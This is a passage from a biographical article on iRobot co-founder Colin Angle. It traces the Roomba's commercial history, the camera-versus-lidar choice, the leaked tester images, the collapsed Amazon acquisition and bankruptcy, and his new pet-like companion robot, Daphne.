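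### Going public

The Roomba quickly increased iRobot's revenue, but profits came more slowly. Revenue rose from $14.8 million in 2002 to $54.3 million in 2003 and $95.0 million in 2004, according to the prospectus for the company's share offering. iRobot lost $10.8 million in 2002. In 2003 it made a gross profit of $17.0 million, but selling and administrative expenses nearly tripled to $20.5 million and research and development cost another $3.8 million, leaving a loss of $7.4 million.

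In 2004 iRobot reported a profit of $219,000. Without the accounting change, which added $2.5 million to gross profit, the company would have lost about $2 million.

iRobot did better the next year, with revenue of nearly $142 million and a pre-tax profit of $2.8 million, according to its *Annual Report 2005* (2006). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 9, 2005, at an offer price of $24, and a robot sounded the opening bell. At that price, the 23.4 million shares in existence a few months later would have been worth about $560 million. Before the offering, iRobot had lost a total of $24.3 million since its founding and had $9.2 million in cash. It expected the offering to raise its cash to about $74 million.

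By then iRobot had sold more than 1.5 million Roombas. Angle and Greiner told shareholders that still only 1% of North American homes had one. In 2019 Angle said that about 10% of US homes had an iRobot robot and that Roombas were the best-selling vacuums of any kind in the country. He joked that he had been a high-tech entrepreneur for years but had no success until he "became a vacuum cleaner salesman".

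VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* estimates iRobot's share of the robot vacuum market at 88% around the same time. The figure is probably for the United States, since the company's world share never rose much above two-thirds. iRobot had sold 35 million vacuums by the end of 2020. Annual revenue peaked at about $1.56 billion in 2021, but profit had already started to fall, from $147 million in 2020 to $30 million in 2021.

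### Cameras against lasers

For its first 13 years, the Roomba cleaned without a map, while competitors' robots began driving in neat rows. Neato, a Californian company, began selling a robot with lidar in 2010 for about $400. Lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects, and a spinning lidar sensor can map a room within seconds.

iRobot at first defended the old method. Paolo Pirjanian, then its chief technology officer, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CTO Paolo Pirjanian Talks Present and Future of Robotics* that robots from LG, Samsung and Neato finished faster but cleaned much worse. He blamed industry standards that measured how much floor a robot covered in a given time. This was a reasonable objection to the tests. It was not much of an argument against maps, because a robot that knows where it has been can also go over the floor twice.

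In 2015, the Roomba 980 became the first Roomba to map its surroundings, using a camera. Angle told Fridman that iRobot had deliberately avoided lasers and spent years on visual navigation because he could see that the phone industry was making cameras and processors better and cheaper every year. He thought that processors capable of machine vision had become cheap enough for household robots around 2017. Images also let a robot tell a sock from a power cord, or work out that a room with a refrigerator is a kitchen, whereas a laser can only detect that something is in the way.

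Lidar had more immediate advantages than a camera, which needs light and visible features to track. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. It also became cheap much sooner than Angle's strategy assumed. In 2016 the Chinese company Roborock made a lidar vacuum for Xiaomi that sold in China for about $250, compared with the Roomba 980's launch price of $899. Chinese companies such as Roborock and Ecovacs then improved their robots quickly and took customers from iRobot around the world.

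Angle was right that household robots would need to recognize objects, but he mistakenly treated cameras and lidar as alternatives. His competitors could use a cheap laser for navigation and add a camera to detect obstacles. He came close to endorsing this combination for cars, telling Fridman that a cheap lidar as a backup might not be "the worst idea in the world". iRobot did not adopt lidar across its main range until 2025, after he had left.

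### Maps of the home

Choosing cameras also meant that millions of people would have to trust a moving camera in their homes. The first controversy came in July 2017, when Reuters reported that Angle hoped to sell maps of customers' homes to Amazon, Apple or Google within a couple of years. Reuters later corrected the story to say that he had spoken of sharing the maps for free, with customers' consent.

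Angle replied to his critics that September in IEEE Spectrum's *Interview iRobot CEO Colin Angle on Privacy and Robots in the Home* (2017). He argued that for people to say "turn on the lights in the kitchen", their home needs a record of which room is the kitchen and which lights are in it. A Roomba could supply this information to other companies' devices because it already drove through every room. He promised iRobot would not sell customers' data. He said a map would leave the robot only if the customer asked to see it, and that "none of the images ever leave the robot".

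Angle presented the moving camera as good for privacy. He argued that a fixed camera watches a room all the time, but a robot, like a butler, cannot see people once it has left the room.

The correction matters because selling maps without customers' knowledge is very different from sending them to a lighting system at a customer's request. But the promise not to sell data addressed only part of the concern. A map shared for free still reaches another company, and a customer who agrees to share it for the lighting may not know what else that company can do with it.

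Angle repeated his promises to Fridman in 2019, saying that iRobot had published a privacy manifesto and applied the European Union's data protection rules even where the law did not require it. He admitted that printing these commitments on the Roomba's box would reduce sales, and said that people got upset about privacy breaches and then bought the cheapest product in the store. He wanted a simple public standard for privacy, like the grades for meat, so that buyers could reward companies for good behavior. He was probably right about buyers, but if so, iRobot had little to gain commercially from strict privacy beyond avoiding a scandal.

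### The leaked test images

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that private pictures taken by test Roombas had ended up on social media. Its follow-up article, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), covered the testers' side. The pictures came from the homes of employees and volunteers who had agreed to run development robots. iRobot sent the pictures to contractors, including the San Francisco company Scale AI, whose workers labeled the objects in them to train iRobot's recognition software.

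In 2020, workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of the images captured by robot vacuums in online groups where they discussed their jobs. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child. The reporter Eileen Guo said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* that the groups were on Facebook and Discord.

Angle responded on LinkedIn that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. He defended the collection itself as necessary. Scary Mommy's *Big Brother* quotes him as saying that it "enables us to build the intelligence inside our products". He did not accept that it was a problem for contract workers to see testers' faces. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after MIT Technology Review first asked about the images.

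The leak showed that Angle's promise to customers depended on pictures from other people's homes. A robot can recognize a sock without sending pictures anywhere only because its maker has already trained it on such pictures, which people had to look at to label. The leak did not break the promise itself, and nobody showed that pictures from an ordinary customer's Roomba had leaked.

Angle's argument that the testers had consented was weaker. Nearly a dozen testers complained to MIT Technology Review, and several showed it the agreements they had made with iRobot. The main agreement allowed the company to use video and images for machine learning but did not mention that people outside the company would look at them. iRobot's spokesman said that tests involving labeled images had additional terms, but the company would not release its agreements for the leaked images. One tester, who worked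 in information technology at a bank, had understood that people would label his videos and thought iRobot had explained this responsibly, but even he objected that a contractor had been able to export the data.

iRobot had also promised testers that its suppliers would observe "strict confidentiality", and the workers who posted the pictures plainly had not. The company said that it had notified the people in the 15 images. It did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would notify the other testers.

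## The failed sale to Amazon, his departure and his next company

On August 4, 2022, iRobot agreed to sell itself to Amazon for $61 a share in cash, or about $1.7 billion including debt. Angle was to stay on as chief executive. The company was already losing ground. Fortune (2025) reports that it had been worth $3.56 billion in 2021, more than twice Amazon's offer.

The sale needed approval from competition authorities, and iRobot kept losing money while it waited. In July 2023 it borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Carlyle, to be repaid within three years. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank that supported the sale, called this a bridge loan, meant to carry iRobot through until Amazon took over. Amazon would now be buying a company with more debt, so the two sides amended their agreement on July 24. Cheddar reported that the new price was 15% lower, which works out to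 about $52 a share. That is why some reports put the deal at $1.7 billion and others at $1.4 billion.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared the sale in June 2023, but the European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the European Union, opened an in-depth investigation on July 6. According to SCL's *Amazon/iRobot* (2023), iRobot's shares rose sharply in late November on rumors that the Commission would also approve the sale. On November 27, however, the Commission sent Amazon a statement of objections, a formal document setting out its concerns about the merger.

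### The regulators' case

Amazon runs the online store where iRobot's rivals sell many of their vacuums. The European Commission's *Commission sends Amazon Statement of Objections over proposed acquisition of iRobot* (2023) lists what Amazon could do to those rivals if it owned iRobot. Amazon could remove their vacuums from the store or show them less often in search results and advertisements. It could also deny them labels such as "Amazon's choice", or make it more expensive for them to advertise and sell. The Commission thought this would matter most in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, where shoppers rely on Amazon to discover robot vacuums and decide which to buy.

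Amazon also earns money when a rival's vacuum sells in its store, so it would lose some of that income by hurting rivals. The Commission therefore had to argue that Amazon would gain more than it lost.

An example with assumed figures shows how that could happen. Suppose Amazon earns $40 on any robot vacuum sold in its store and, as iRobot's owner, would earn another $60 for making each Roomba. If it hides a rival's vacuum and loses 100 sales of it, Amazon gives up $4,000. It earns $100 for each of those 100 customers who buys a Roomba from Amazon instead, so hiding the rival's vacuum is profitable if more than 40 of them switch. If Amazon didn't own iRobot, it would earn only $40 from each switch and could at best break even.

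The Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon would probably gain more than it lost, partly because it would also get more data from iRobot's users. The Commission expected higher prices, lower quality and less innovation. Its argument depends on the size of the gains and losses, but its announcement gives no figures for them.

After the deal ended, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, said it had also examined whether Amazon would favor its own products over rivals', and what this would mean for innovation, privacy and new companies trying to enter the market. It said it had found "significant concerns", but it never took the case to court, so no judge ruled on them.

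### The end of the deal and Angle's departure

Amazon and iRobot signed the termination on January 28, 2024, and announced it the next day. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles". No regulator had formally blocked the sale, though many later accounts say otherwise. The Commission had until February 14 to decide, and the companies gave up about two weeks earlier, presumably because they expected to lose. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, still described the findings as preliminary in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU action scuppers Amazon's iRobot buy* (2024).

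Angle stepped down as chairman and chief executive on the day of the announcement. He said that he and the board had agreed the company would be "better served by a new leader with turnaround experience" (iRobot, 2024). He kept his seat on the board until his term ended in May and agreed to stay on as a senior adviser for up to 12 months. Glen Weinstein, the chief legal officer, took over as interim chief executive.

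The figures published that day make the stated reason easy to believe. iRobot expected revenue of $891 million for 2023, down 25% from the year before, and an operating loss of $265 million to $285 million. It was cutting about 350 jobs, or 31% of its workforce. Angle had spent years trying to make iRobot more than a vacuum company, but on the day he left, his successors stopped all work on products other than floor cleaners, including a robot lawn mower.

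Amazon owed iRobot a termination fee, a sum agreed in advance that one party to a merger pays the other if the deal fails. It came to $94 million, but very little of it was available to run the company:

| Use of the fee | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Financial advisers (about 20%) | $19 million |
| Immediate repayment of the Carlyle loan | $35 million |
| Reserve for later loan repayments | $40 million |

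iRobot could spend some of the reserve on inventory, within limits. Even the whole fee would have covered only about a third of the operating loss for 2023. The company had $185 million in cash at the end of that year, but most of it came from the loan.

### Bankruptcy and sale to Picea

To cut costs, iRobot planned to move engineering work to cheaper countries and rely more on outside manufacturers to help design its products as well as build them. This made sense for a company short of money, but it made iRobot more dependent on its suppliers.

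Gary Cohen became iRobot's permanent chief executive in 2024. Tuohy (2025) writes in *iRobot’s bankruptcy isn’t the end* that Cohen spent 2025 warning investors that iRobot could run out of cash unless it found a buyer, and that the last potential deal fell through. On December 14, 2025, the company filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Under the plan, its main manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics of China, would take it over.

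iRobot also owed Picea almost $100 million, according to CNBC's *Former iRobot CEO calls Roomba maker's bankruptcy 'a tragedy for consumers'* (2025). It listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $100 million and $500 million. Shareholders, whom Amazon had offered $61 a share, would get nothing, 9to5Mac reported. iRobot announced on January 23, 2026, that the takeover was complete, according to *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website.

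Cohen told Tuohy that he saw the bankruptcy as a new start for iRobot. Angle was much less cheerful about it.

### The dispute over why iRobot failed

Angle called the bankruptcy "avoidable" and said that opposition to the Amazon sale had removed iRobot's best chance to grow. In Fox Business' *iRobot co-founder says FTC's opposition to Amazon deal was 'wrong-minded'*, he argued that founders and investors count on being able to sell their companies, so blocking those sales discourages people from starting companies. He also thought the FTC's staff were hostile to mergers in general. On a podcast excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Colin Angle on FTC regulation*, he recalled that examiners had newspaper articles about blocked deals on their doors, like "celebratory monuments of their success".

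Angle is probably right that Amazon would have kept iRobot out of bankruptcy. A loss of under $300 million a year was ruinous for iRobot but small for Amazon. His claim that iRobot would also have been "innovating like crazy" is a guess about how Amazon would have run it.

iRobot's sales were falling well before the Commission raised any objection, so regulators do not appear to have started the decline. The 25% fall reported for 2023 implies revenue of about $1.19 billion in 2022, the year the deal was signed, which was already roughly 24% below the 2021 peak. Angle's own dates also suggest an earlier start. He told Semafor in 2026 that iRobot had kept a significant lead for 17 years, and counting from the Roomba's launch, that lead ended around 2019.

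The long wait may well have made things worse. *Robotics industry reacts to iRobot's bankruptcy* (Crowe, 2025) includes a post by Bob Hutchins, the founder of Human Voice Media, who thought that a company expecting a buyer becomes careful and puts off big investments while its competitors carry on. The deal was pending for nearly 18 months, but the companies did not formally notify the Commission until June 1, 2023, ten months after signing, and the Commission sent its objections less than six months later. Companies often hold preliminary talks with the Commission before they notify it, so both sides may share the blame for the first ten months.

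Angle has also disputed the substance of the European case, telling TechCrunch that iRobot had only 12% of the EU market and that its share was falling. This argument has some merit. The Commission was worried about Amazon's power as a store, which does not depend on iRobot's size, but Amazon would profit from hiding rivals only if enough of their customers then bought a Roomba, and fewer would have done so if Europeans were already abandoning the brand. But Amazon could have steered shoppers toward the Roomba and cut its price, so a small share in 2023 does not show what would have happened later. The argument is weaker in the United States, where iRobot still had 42% of the market at the time of its bankruptcy, according to Fortune.

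Gary Shapiro, the head of the Consumer Technology Association, went further than Angle, claiming that the FTC knew it would lose in American courts and therefore persuaded European regulators to stop the sale. Crowe's article quotes no evidence for this. The Commission did say that it had cooperated closely with other competition authorities, but such cooperation is ordinary in international mergers and does not show that the FTC persuaded the Commission.

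### Chinese competition and iRobot's own decisions

Angle's other explanation is competition from China. He told Fortune (2025) that the business had become "a cage match", with Chinese companies quickly copying products while their home market stayed largely closed to iRobot. Fortune also reports that China has offered discounts of up to 20% on some domestic appliances to revive spending after the pandemic. Such protection may have helped iRobot's rivals grow and lower their costs, but it does not explain their better navigation, since iRobot could have bought cheap lidar sensors too.

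Helen Greiner, who had left the company long before, put regulators first in her own list of causes, followed by tariffs, cheap Chinese lidar, debt and share buybacks. She called taking on debt "crazy" because it delays cost cuts while the problems grow, and said the money for buybacks should have gone to innovation or new products. Angle was in charge when iRobot borrowed from Carlyle, bought back its shares and decided against lidar, so her criticism partly applies to his leadership, although she is sometimes counted on his side of the argument.

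Bob Little, the chief of robotics strategy at the components maker Novanta, said iRobot had spent more than $400 million on buybacks, twice the Carlyle loan. He also thought that the company had too few engineers, relied on old patents and was too far from its factories. Yet he agreed that blocking the sale may have led to a worse outcome. Investors had pressed for buybacks when iRobot was profitable, and nobody could be sure then that it would need the money, but $400 million would have paid for a great deal of product development.

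Josh Orenstein, a technology executive at Lindeman & Associates, blamed slow development. He wrote that iRobot spent ten years on a lawn mower that never went on sale, while Chinese companies could take a product from concept to market in six months. He gave no source for either figure, but iRobot's decision to abandon the lawn mower in 2024 fits his account.

Of the causes of iRobot's bankruptcy, tariffs are the hardest to judge from the filing. iRobot owed US customs about $3.4 million in tariffs, far less than it owed Picea. But that figure excludes the tariffs it had already paid, and tariffs also reduce profits or raise prices on every robot a company imports.

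Most plausibly, competitors with better and cheaper products weakened iRobot, its own spending left it with little protection, and the end of the Amazon deal removed its most likely rescue. Angle's account is strongest on the loss of the deal, but it leaves out much of why iRobot needed the deal.

The outcome is still awkward for the regulators. The FTC had listed privacy among its concerns about Amazon, and a Chinese manufacturer now owns a company whose robots map American homes. Shapiro quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, making this complaint. But Picea was not the alternative in January 2024, and regulators reviewing a merger have to judge the proposed buyer.

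### Familiar Machines & Magic

Angle founded his next company soon after leaving iRobot. TMTPost's *iRobot Co-Founder Colin Angle Raises $30 Million for New Home Robotics Venture* (2024) describes a filing that showed $15 million from eight investors toward a goal of $30 million, so its title is misleading. By the time the company showed its first robot, it said it had raised the full amount. It is based in Woburn, Massachusetts, and has hired people from iRobot, Boston Dynamics and Disney.

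On May 4, 2026, Angle presented a prototype called Daphne at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in New York. Daphne is a "Familiar", a term for the animal companions of witches and wizards in folklore. It walks on four legs, has 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and wears a furry, touch-sensitive coat. KSL NewsRadio's *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026) compares its size to a bulldog's. It makes animal-like sounds but does not talk, and it has no screen. Angle wants it to greet its owner after work, follow people around the house and nudge them to go for a walk when they have spent too long on their phones.

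Crowe (2026), in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots*, describes how the robot chooses what to do. A small AI model uses input from cameras and microphones to interpret facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. A second system, trained on thousands of very short stories, then picks a response that suits the situation, the robot's personality and what it remembers about its owner. The company hired Hollywood screenwriters to write stories for this training.

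Angle told TechRadar in *'This is the robot I wanted to build forever'* that he had been thinking about the idea for 30 years. He had already called Attila an "artificial creature" in the title of his master's thesis. He also said the Familiar had been impossible six months earlier, which is hard to take literally because the company had been working on it for longer. He meant that AI models and programming tools had recently improved enough for a small team to finish it.

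### Keeping data on the robot

According to Angle, the AI runs on the robot itself, so it can react faster and does not have to constantly stream video and sound to the company's servers. This design matters more than it did for the Roomba, because a Familiar is supposed to recognize family members, watch their moods and remember what they do.

Processing data on the robot does not answer every privacy question. Familiar Machines may still need recordings from real homes to improve its models. iRobot needed them too, and its test images leaked. Angle told TechRadar that home security was not "a launch feature", which leaves open whether the cameras will later have other uses.

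### Why it is not a humanoid

Angle thinks humanoid robots belong in industry for now. He has joined the board of Boston Dynamics, which makes one, but he told TechRadar that it would be a long time before they had a place in the home. He argues that people who see a robot with hands and a face expect it to handle objects and understand them as a person would, which today's robots cannot do. The Roomba avoided this problem because buyers expected it only to clean the floor.

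He applies the same reasoning to pets. "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint," he told Crowe, because everybody knows how a dog behaves. The Familiar looks like what he calls an "abstract bear", an animal that few people have lived with. This avoids comparison with a real dog's movements, but buyers will still care most about whether the robot is as good to have around as a dog.

Angle has not ruled out humanoids for good. He told Crowe that once they come into the home, people will want them to be "familiar" and not uncanny. He sees the first robot as the start of a platform that could take other forms.

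### Selling companionship

The company plans to start selling Familiars in 2027. Angle has not given a price but says that anyone who can afford a pet will be able to afford one. Particle.news' *Colin Angle Launches Familiar Machines & Magic, Showing Pet-Like AI Robot* reports that owners will pay for the robot up front and then pay a subscription. Angle hopes to reach, among others, retired people who like animals but worry about looking after one.

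Angle claims that a million Familiars would have more economic value than all the Roombas ever sold, "by a large margin". iRobot had sold more than 50 million robots by 2024. Even at $200 each, roughly the first Roomba's price, those sales would total $10 billion, so each Familiar would have to bring in more than $10,000. An owner might pay that much over many years if the robot really costs as much as a dog and stays in use that long.

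Earlier companion robots give little reason for confidence. Sony sold about 150,000 of its Aibo robot dogs before discontinuing them in 2006, and a new version in 2018 sold more than 20,000 in Japan shortly after its release. Angle admits the field has had "more failures than successes". He may again face Chinese competitors, and perhaps local ones. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on a Boston Dynamics spinout that is building robots for people to hug.

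Maja Matarić, a professor at the University of Southern California who helped found the study of robots that give social support, is more hopeful. When she first saw the prototype, she got down on the ground and hugged it. She thinks it could be useful in nursing homes. But she advises the company, and her first reaction is weak evidence that an owner will still care for the robot after a year.

It may not be very hard to get people attached to a machine. BBC Science Focus' *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, published in August 2026, asks whether building a robot that people can bond with is "such a big deal". Some Japanese owners held funerals for Aibos that nobody could repair. Attachment that strong would be a commercial success for Angle, but it would also give his company a lot of power over lonely or elderly customers who pay a monthly fee to keep a companion. Running the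 AI on the robot could help the robot outlive the company, if it still works when the subscription ends.
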